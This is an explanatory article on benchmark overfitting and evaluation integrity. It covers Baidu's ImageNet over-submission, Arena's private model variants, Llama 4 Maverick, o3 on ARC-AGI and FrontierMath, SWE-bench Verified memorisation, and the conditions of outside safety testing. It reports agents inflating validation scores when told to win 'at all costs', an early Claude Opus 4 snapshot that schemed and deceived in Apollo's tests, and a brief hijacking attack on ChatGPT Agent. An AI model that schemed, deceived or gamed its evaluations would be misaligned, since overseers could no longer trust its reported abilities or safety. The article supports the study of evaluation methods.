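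The protection does little harm to honest contestants. When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, the rankings hardly changed. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found a vulnerability that lets contestants severely overfit the leaderboard when the hidden set is small. The simplest version of the Ladder also assumes that each contestant has only one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed for the same accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so an organiser would need about 30 times as many questions against a contestant with 30 accounts.

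### Baidu's 200 submissions

In 2015 a team from Baidu, the Chinese internet company, used at least 30 accounts to submit answers to the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a contest in which programs identified the objects in photographs. Entrants sent their answers to a server that held the correct labels and returned a score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) mentions this contest among its examples of test sets that people reuse adaptively.

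On 19 May 2015, ImageNet's organisers reminded entrants of the rule on the server's page that "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week" (ImageNet, 2015). In a second notice on 2 June, they reported that the Baidu team had made at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015 (ImageNet, 2015). The limit would have allowed about 48 in that period. The team made more than 40 submissions in five days in March.

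Baidu had first reported an error rate of 5.98%. Microsoft then reported 4.94% and Google 4.8% in February, and Baidu reported 4.58% on 11 May, 0.22 percentage points lower than Google (AIwire, 2015).

The organisers said the extra submissions helped the team in two ways. It could pick the best of many very similar programs, a gain the organisers called "small but potentially significant", and it could choose its research directions by their results on the test data. The hidden set contained 100,000 images, so the standard error at Baidu's final error rate was about 0.07 percentage points. Picking the best of 200 equally good, independent entries would have gained about 0.18 points, nearly the whole lead over Google. Baidu's entries were probably too alike for picking to help that much, but choosing research directions by test score could have added to the gain. So most of the improvement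 from 5.98% was probably real, but the lead over Google may not have been. The organisers did not try to settle this, saying they had to stay neutral and could not review any team's results.

The organizers told Baidu's team that its results were not directly comparable with other entrants'. They also asked Baidu not to submit anything to the server or the contest for 12 months, because later programs might build on what the team had learned from the test data.

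Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for the "mistake" but also defended it. In a statement reproduced in *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, he argued that the limit applied to each person, and that his team's paper had five authors. The wording of the rule was ambiguous, but even on his reading the team could have made only ten submissions a week, and it made more than 40 in less than a week. After an internal inquiry, Baidu told its staff that Wu had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed him.

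### Less overfitting than feared

Hundreds of researchers followed ImageNet's rules but still spent years tuning their programs to the same photographs. If reusing a test makes its scores less reliable, some of their combined progress might have been illusory. Two 2019 studies looked for this effect and found much less of it than the theory had led people to fear.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of images. They took new pictures from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, producing 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They then tested classifiers developed over a decade. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

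Such a drop can have several causes, which Recht and colleagues write as a sum:

change in error = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the part of the drop caused by tuning on the old test set. The distribution gap arises if the new images are harder. Sampling error, the chance variation in which images were picked, was too small to explain the drop. One program's results can't separate the effects of tuning from those of harder images, but comparing many programs can help. Later programs had gone through more rounds of tuning by the field, so if tuning caused the drop, their scores should have fallen more than those of earlier programs.

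Programs that scored higher on the old test lost less accuracy on the new one. On CIFAR-10, an early method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, and the best program only from 98.4% to 95.5%. Each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The ranking of the programs hardly changed.

Harder images are the more likely explanation for the drop. When Recht and colleagues built another ImageNet test from the photographs that human labellers had most often matched to the category, average accuracy was 2 points above the original level instead of 12 below. All the photographs had correct labels, so a seemingly minor choice about which to include moved the result by 14 points. The study shows that the field's progress was real, but it does not completely rule out adaptive overfitting, because tuning could have inflated every program's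 score by about the same amount.

Kaggle contests allow a more direct check, because the organisers randomly split the hidden cases into a public part, on which contestants see their scores throughout the contest, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each, focusing on the 34 that were scored by plain accuracy. They first examined all the entries, then the top tenth by public score, where overfitting should be worst. Finally, they tested whether the gaps between the two scores were larger than a random split would produce.

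In nearly all 34 competitions, public and private scores rose together. The top entries showed some gaps between the two scores, typically of less than one percentage point. Many of these gaps were larger than chance would predict, so there was probably some overfitting, but too little to matter much. The worst exceptions had unusual test sets. One had only 90 public cases, another drew all its data from seven people, and a third was not split into public and private cases in a properly random way.

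Public scores could still mislead individual contestants. In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in physics data, Luboš Motl's team led the public ranking after adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team came eighth on the private data, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). A later review of the platform, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel but vary considerably, with large gaps in some contests.

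The size of the tests explains part of this. The busiest of the 34 accuracy contests that Roelofs and colleagues examined received 35,247 submissions, but its public part contained 249,344 cases. Even if all the entries had been equally good and independent, the luckiest would have gained only about 0.4 percentage points. Luck could raise a score much more on a safety test with 200 requests.

Contestants' behaviour probably helps too. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder without knowing it. Another explanation, from Mania and colleagues, is that errors overlap across the whole field, because competing programs make such similar predictions that there are few truly different ones to choose from.

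### Language models in 2026

AI agents can now do the tuning themselves, and they can try hundreds of versions. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus eight machine-learning tasks, including training a language model. For up to several hundred rounds, the agents changed a training program and checked the result on a validation set. Their results on a separate set they never saw stayed close to the validation results throughout. The agents did at least as well when they learned only whether each version had beaten the previous best (a one-bit form of the Ladder) as when they saw full scores.

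Bertran and colleagues think that successful methods are simple enough to describe briefly, and that a brief description can hold little information about the peculiarities of one test set. To check this, they had a second agent rebuild each improved model from a description of at most 32 tokens, without access to the validation data. The rebuilt model performed nearly as well as the original, or better, in 38 of 41 cases.

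The researchers could also make the agents overfit by giving them the validation cases themselves and telling them to maximise the score "at all costs". In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. A second agent given a short description could not reproduce the inflated results in any of the 38. This is good evidence that hiding the cases and reporting only scores protects a test against ordinary development. But the validation sets had at least 5,000 cases, so the finding may not apply to small safety tests.

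Language-model benchmarks also tend to report many scores instead of one, which can weaken the Ladder's protection. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, consider users who weight tasks differently, so a benchmark has many possible winners. With a fixed number of tasks, the test set size needed for reliable results grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of tasks reaches the order of that logarithm, the required size can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. If submissions rose from 100 to 10,000, the logarithm would double, but the square root would increase tenfold.

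Allouah and Duchi then attacked four real benchmarks with a variant of the majority-vote method. Each entry was a "router", a rule that sent every question to one of two existing language models. The attacker submitted thousands of random routers (up to 32,768 on three of the benchmarks), kept those that did well according to the feedback and combined them by majority vote. In one condition, the leaderboard revealed an overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, it showed an entry's score on each task if no earlier entry had matched or beaten it on every task.

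| Average over four benchmarks | Overall records only | Separate task scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between published and held-out best score, exceeded in one trial in ten | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
| Trials in which the final router came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones | 48.5% | 95.2% |

The final router never came first on the held-out questions, so none of its wins were real. Ordinary developers do not submit thousands of random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal work leads to the same problem. But developers need detailed scores by task to find a model's weaknesses, so withholding those scores makes the test less useful to them, even though it also makes the test harder to overfit.

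For a ranking, it matters most that all developers have the same opportunity. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models, including small language models, on five benchmarks. For each of eight designs per benchmark, they tried 30 random combinations of training settings and chose the best on either a validation set or the test set itself. Choosing on the test set raised the average score by 0.1 to 2.8 points. For most designs, this was less than the normal variation between runs.

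When every design got this advantage, the rankings barely changed, and the same design came first on every benchmark. When only one design got it, 18 of the 40 moved up at least one place. Fregonara and colleagues chose the settings at random, so a developer who adapts them to earlier scores might gain more. Their result also explains why private testing on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for chatbots, led to complaints about unequal access, since such an advantage can change the rankings when only some developers have it.

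## Special versions of language models on public leaderboards

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts and judge the answers, so the test changes every day and developers have no fixed list of questions to overfit. A developer can still tune a version of a model for those visitors, or try many versions and publish only one score. Fixed tests have had the same problem. Widely reported scores for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's o3 came from versions that differed from the ones released to the public.

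### From votes to ratings

The site began in May 2023 as an academic project, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or for a tie. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings.

A simple average of wins would flatter models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each language model i a positive strength πᵢ and sets the chance that i beats j at πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes together and converts them to ratings R on a scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

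P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points about 51%. If model A leads model B by 100 points and B leads model C by 100, the rating formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) list three assumptions behind the rating calculation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*: the votes are an unbiased sample of each model's performance, the conditions stay the same, and a chain of comparisons connects every model to every other. The rating measures only what voters prefer, so a developer can raise it by making answers more likeable without making them more accurate.

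### The Llama 4 entry

In early April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models with downloadable weights. It announced that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the Arena, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, testers then discovered that Meta had entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version optimised for conversation, instead of the model they had downloaded.

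Meta had partly disclosed its use of a special version. In its announcement, which a reader of Zvi's newsletter on AI quoted at the time, Meta credited the score to "an experimental chat version". The entry's name also included "experimental". But according to heise online, Meta gave no indication that the result did not apply to the freely available model. Readers could easily have thought "experimental" meant that the whole release was new.

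The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that LMArena had added the downloadable version of Maverick, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder also noted that the gaps between models' scores are often marginal, so a fall of about thirty places sounds worse than it is. The released Maverick was not a weak model, either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, places it 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks (*Llama 4 Maverick*). However, anyone who chose it for its Arena score got a different model from the one that had earned that score.

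The operator published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles so that people could read the answers. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, it wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also promised to update its rules, which had not specifically forbidden customised versions. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of variants. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, separately denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. The switch of versions is not evidence for or against that accusation.

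The episode was mainly a failure of disclosure, which outsiders could prove because they had their own copies of the weights that Meta could not alter. If a company serves a model only from its own machines, it could quietly replace that model with the tuned version after people complained, and critics could no longer compare the two.

### Twenty-seven private entries

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions that Meta had tried. The site openly lets developers test unreleased models under codenames. Willison described an unexplained "gpt2-chatbot" that appeared in April 2024 and turned out to be OpenAI's, and he noted that the operators had a published policy on anonymous models. But readers of the leaderboard did not know how many versions a company had tested before its official entry.

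Singh and colleagues investigated how many private model variants companies had on the leaderboard. Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere, which develops language models and competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this interest. They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To count the private variants, they collected another 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 from Meta, all in March, and 10 from Google. A separate leaderboard for models that read images had 16 more from Meta. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

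Publishing only the best of many private entries inflates the score through luck, as it does on a fixed test. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Both figures are simulated and don't measure what happened on the site.

Their experiments on the real leaderboard are better evidence. They first entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operator they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

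Each score for the identical copies had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, so chance can easily produce a 17-point difference and a gap of a few places on the leaderboard. A developer who published only the higher of those two scores would mostly be reporting noise. The 38-point difference between the larger models is about twice its standard error, so it more likely reflects a real preference among voters than luck. Publishing only the higher score there would probably mean choosing a version that suited the voters better.

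### How large the advantage was

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ and is unrelated to the site's actual scores. This objection is right, as the two conflicting figures illustrate. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports that order of magnitude. Against evenly matched opponents, a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 equally good entries would gain about 14 points, and the luckiest of Meta's 27 about 13. With only 1,000 votes per entry, the luckiest of the 27 would gain about 22. This much luck can decide which model ranks first when scores are close, but it almost certainly cannot explain the gap between the two versions of Maverick, most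 of which must have come from the tuning.

LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new users vote. It does shrink, but only gradually if the old votes still count. If luck inflated a model's score over its first 3,000 votes, it takes another 3,000 to halve the inflation, and the launch announcements have gone out by then.

LMArena says that any larger gain has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This is a fair point for a developer that wants to please people like the Arena's voters. It justifies private testing, but not withholding the other scores. Readers who know that a score is the best of 27 can take that into account. LMArena first responded publicly to the paper by saying that it published only the score of the model that a company released. Willison found this disappointing because it didn't address the complaint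 that companies could enter dozens of models and quietly drop all but the winner.

The charge of favouritism is weaker. LMArena replied that any developer may submit as many variants as the system can handle, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere in 2025, including vision models. But it also promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several variants, which suggests that some developers hadn't known this from the earlier wording. Large companies made far more use of the option, whether or not anyone intended to favour them.

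### Unequal shares of the votes

A model that appears in more battles gets a more precise rating, and its developer sees more of the prompts that visitors write. Singh and colleagues found that a single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles. The highest share for a single model was 22% at xAI and 17.9% at Meta, but only 3.3% at Reka, a small start-up. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%.

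LMArena disputed the share of open models, saying that the paper put it at 8.8% and that its own figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues count 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena did not deny that it sampled some models more often. It said that it showed the best models more to improve visitors' experience, and that large companies often make several of the best.

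Developers that receive more prompts from the site can also prepare better for future ones. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. To test how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different amounts of it and compared them with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

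| Share of Arena data in the final training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while general knowledge scores fell slightly. LMArena replied that an AI judge had picked the winners and that the result did not represent the live site, where people vote. Singh and colleagues had relied on ArenaHard's close agreement with the Arena's rankings, but that agreement, found among ordinary models, may not hold for models trained for the test. The experiment shows that Arena data teaches a model something specific to such prompts, but not how many rating points a company would gain.

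Singh and colleagues' last complaint is about retired models. The operator listed 47, but they found 205 that it had almost stopped showing to visitors. Removing a model can affect the rankings of those that remain, because the prompts change over time. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through, as the mix of tasks changed, altered the order of the other three. LMArena accepted the criticism about transparency and agreed to mark retired models clearly.

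### The Arena's rules in 2026

Arena describes what it has changed in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, and in a newer, undated version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The changes include some of Singh and colleagues' recommendations, but not the two aimed at private testing.

| Recommendation | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score permanently | Arena shares private results only with the developer, which may withdraw an unreleased model |
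| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no stated limit |
| Remove equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such requirement |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

Developers cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score. A company may also launch a model on the site and receive a score before the general release. It must then confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the entry if the two turn out to differ. This rule would have covered a case like Maverick's, although Arena relies on the developer's word until somebody notices a difference.

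Since September 2025, Arena has tagged scores that began in anonymous testing as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. LMArena had proposed a narrower rule that applied only to developers that tested more than ten models in parallel. The current policy does not specify how many votes are enough or whether votes cast before release still count.

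The entries now describe the tested system more precisely. The changelog distinguishes models by reasoning effort and sometimes by harness, as in "gpt-5.5-xhigh (codex-harness)". The April rules let the developer of a public model choose its system prompt, but the newer version omits this permission. Arena reports a range of ranks beside each model's position to show which differences could be noise. It also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, so its published votes and code are an important check on its independence.

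Even an honest leaderboard entry can become outdated. In July 2026 Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards from votes cast since 1 July, without giving a reason in the changelog. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes why that model is hard to score. Testing it without its safety filters measures a version the public cannot use, but Anthropic can adjust the filtered version at any time.

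### Two versions of o3 on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. On 20 December 2024 the organisers, the ARC Prize Foundation, announced that OpenAI's unreleased o3 had scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles. With about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. Earlier language models had done far worse, and many people took the result as a sign of a new level of reasoning.

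The organisers disclosed at the time that this version was "tuned". OpenAI had told them that it had trained the model on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. This broke no rule, since the foundation publishes those puzzles for training, and the model still had to solve new ones. But nobody had tested a version without that training, so the organisers could not tell how much the training had helped.

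OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. It confirmed to the ARC-AGI organisers that this was a different model from the one they had tested. The released model was smaller, tuned for use in products, and, according to OpenAI, not trained on ARC-AGI data. The organisers tested it and reported scores of 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, too few runs finished to give a reliable score.

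The organisers kept the December results on their leaderboard under the name "o3-preview" and listed the released model separately. Labelled this way, both results are informative, since the first showed what OpenAI could build with heavy computation and the second showed what customers could buy. The gap between them does not measure the effect of the training puzzles, because the model's size, its tuning and the computation had also changed. The original set of puzzles is no longer much of an obstacle, with a best score of 99% according to Epoch AI's page on Maverick.

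### Who could see FrontierMath

On the same day in December, OpenAI also reported that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier systems had solved no more than 2%. When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November, it stressed that the problems, written by dozens of mathematicians, were new and unpublished. It did not mention that OpenAI was paying for the work, but acknowledged the support in a revised version of its paper around the time of the o3 announcement.

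The arrangement drew wide attention only in January 2025, after complaints that contributors had not known about it. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on them.

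Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. As a safeguard, Epoch AI would give OpenAI only the questions for 50 of them and withhold the solutions. But Epoch AI was still completing this held-out set in January, so the set could not have protected the December score, which OpenAI had calculated itself. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the result was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

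The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April. The lower score does not show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because Epoch AI used a different selection of problems, OpenAI may have used a stronger harness and more computation, and the released model was not the one from December. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. However, a developer that has the answers can also use them to check which of several versions does best, which a promise not to train on them does not cover. Earlier disclosure would have let readers take this into account when they first saw the 25% score.

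### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a system can repair faults in real software. OpenAI published its 500 tasks in August 2024, having selected them from an older set after experts removed many defective ones. The system receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its solution. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

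Many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious defects in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a function with the exact name "get_annotation", and so rejected solutions that worked. Others checked for features that nobody had requested. About 82 tasks were defective, so a system that solved all the others would score roughly 84%. Beyond that point, a model could improve largely by guessing or remembering what the faulty tests required. The best published score had already reached 80.9%.

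Models had memorized some of the test material. The tasks come from 12 open-source projects whose code and release notes are public, and AI developers often train models on such material. In one task, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the task's wording in some cases. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's ID.

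GPT-5 could see the answers during this questioning and might have revealed some of them. OpenAI used a second AI judge to look for leaks, and its staff read the strongest examples. The exercise is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it cannot show how many points each model gained from this exposure. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after the same procedure found fewer and milder signs of exposure there. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

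Each company had probably collected the answers along with a great deal of other public code, and OpenAI's findings do not suggest that any of them trained on the test deliberately. Meta, by contrast, chose to tune a version of Maverick for conversation, and OpenAI chose to train o3 on ARC-AGI's practice puzzles. Deliberate tuning may be legitimate, as it was on ARC-AGI, and the developer knows about it and can disclose it. A developer may have to search its training data to discover accidental exposure.

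The remedies differ as well. Requiring developers to submit the released version for testing would have stopped Meta's entry, but it would not address memorised answers, which remain in the released model. For those, evaluators can use held-out questions. They can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their test files so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training. Evaluators can rarely tell from a high score alone whether a model was trained on the answers by accident or on purpose. The training records could show which happened, but developers seldom let outsiders see them.

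## Which version outside safety testers receive

Meta's critics could test the released version of Maverick because they had downloaded it. Outside safety testers usually start before a model's release, when they can get a copy only from the developer, who may still be training the model. The version they test can therefore differ from the one customers get, even if no one intends to mislead. Readers of a safety report need to know which version the testers used and what else the developer decided about the test.

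### From the access agreement to publication

A pre-release test begins with an agreement between the developer and the outside evaluator. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The contract can specify what the evaluator must keep secret and whether the developer may block publication. It may also cover payment, though METR does not accept any. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies give it only access and tokens (free use of their models).

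The developer chooses which version of a model outside testers receive and whether its safeguards stay on. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which let METR's software send prompts to the model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which, judging by its name, had fewer safeguards or none.

Most testers get "black-box" access, which lets them send prompts and read the output but not look inside the model. "Grey-box" access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible token, which makes measurements less noisy. "White-box" access lets testers examine the model's internal calculations and train it further. Deeper access exposes more of the developer's secrets, since an evaluator could use the token probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture. The European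 Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, and that white-box access may suit a model whose release depends on the test.

The developer also decides what to tell the testers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers who can read it can more easily tell a refusal from a lack of ability. OpenAI showed METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and gave it a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR based its assessment mainly on this information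 and supplemented it with its own tests.

METR had relied more on its own tests three months earlier, in June, when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). It hoped to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. As models become too capable for the available tests to measure, evaluators depend more on what the developer tells them. Freezing the tested version does not protect that evidence, because the developer writes the answers to the questionnaire itself.

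The developer also sets the timetable. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results with OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the release, which left little time to act on a worrying result without delaying the release. The developer can also have a say in how the results are written up. For the Claude models released in September 2026, METR wrote a first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording that appeared in Anthropic's system card.

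### Cases from GPT-4.5 to Claude Mythos 5.2

For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect published access times, then spot-checked the results. Many companies don't publish access times, so the collection may not be typical of the industry. The table combines some of its entries with newer cases.

| Model and date | Evaluator | Time | Version tested |
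|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo Research | Not published | Early snapshot |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | First checkpoint supplied four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | Early snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Less than 12 days | Two checkpoints, supplied two days apart |
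| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not published | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR | Findings dated 23 September | Early snapshot |

Under the European code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. METR would have had that long with GPT-5 if its access lasted until the day before release, but the published information doesn't show whether it did. METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days each, half the recommended minimum. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had one week with Claude Opus 4.6, and UK AISI had three working days.

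Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also received Opus 4.6 shortly before its release. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. Declining was more useful to readers than a hurried verdict. If the system card had merely listed Apollo among the testers, readers would not have known that one of the outside tests had produced no conclusion.

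Tests of an early version can make the final model look less capable or more dangerous than it is. METR's result for GPT-4.5 probably understated the final model's abilities if OpenAI kept improving it, so the result could not serve as an upper limit. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 discloses that Apollo advised against releasing an early snapshot, even within Anthropic, because it schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's scenarios. Anthropic attributed much of this to a training fault that made the model too willing to follow harmful instructions, and said it had largely fixed the fault before launch.

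Apollo's warning came early enough for Anthropic to act on it, which is a good reason to test unfinished models. But the warning was about the snapshot, and the repaired model needed its own test. A developer that cites an early test as reassurance also needs to show that later training did not introduce a new problem. This is harder than showing that a known fault is fixed, because nobody knows in advance where to look.

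The newest case has the same gap between test and launch. METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but probably could not fully automate AI research. METR published these observations on 9 November, when they were 47 days old. It gave their date, identified the tested version as an early snapshot and referred readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information. Readers can therefore tell how old the judgement is, but not how the launched model would have done on the same tasks.

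Testing an early checkpoint can also distort comparisons between models. METR found that Mythos 5 generally outperformed an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the apparent progress could therefore have come from training that Mythos Preview received after METR tested it.

### When the model changes during the test

Developers often supply several checkpoints during one evaluation. More than 70 security experts from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, tested several checkpoints of GPT-5. Between early March and late June 2024, outside testers of GPT-4o received versions with different amounts of training and different safeguards. Testers can give useful feedback at every stage, but their combined findings do not describe any single version.

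Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests to one checkpoint and gets 12 harmful answers. The developer then replaces the checkpoint, and the next 100 requests produce 6. The combined failure rate of 9% describes neither version. The tester also can't yet conclude that the update halved the rate, because the difference of 6 percentage points has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The tester has to repeat the first 100 requests on the new checkpoint to learn how it behaves, and a week's access may not leave time for that.

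Testers spend much of their time learning how a model reacts and developing attacks suited to it. An update can also invalidate this work, which never appears in a score. If an attack stops working after an update, the developer may have fixed the weakness, or the model may have changed in a way that a slightly different attack would overcome. The supplied version may also have a configuration fault, as happened when UK AISI tried to check the final safeguards of GPT-5.5.

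Readers of published reports often cannot tell whether any of this happened. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, whether its conclusions hold more generally, or whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access, in which testers keep the same model even after the developer produces a newer one. Others could then repeat the test, and the developer would find it harder to publish only the best runs.

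Giving testers stable access takes computing power and staff time, but it doesn't have to delay improvements to the product. The harder choice is whether to give testers the final version for a few days or an earlier one for several weeks. The earlier version is better for developing difficult tests and finding serious faults, but results from the final version are better evidence about what customers will use. Testers therefore need to repeat at least the most important tests on the final version.

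### Finding weaknesses and testing the repairs

Some outside testing is meant to change the model. In find-and-fix testing, the tester sends the developer a private report on how to repeat a successful attack. The developer repairs the safeguard, and the tester tries the old attack and new variants on the repaired version. Government institutes do much of this work. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined them with a method for hijacking the agent, in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

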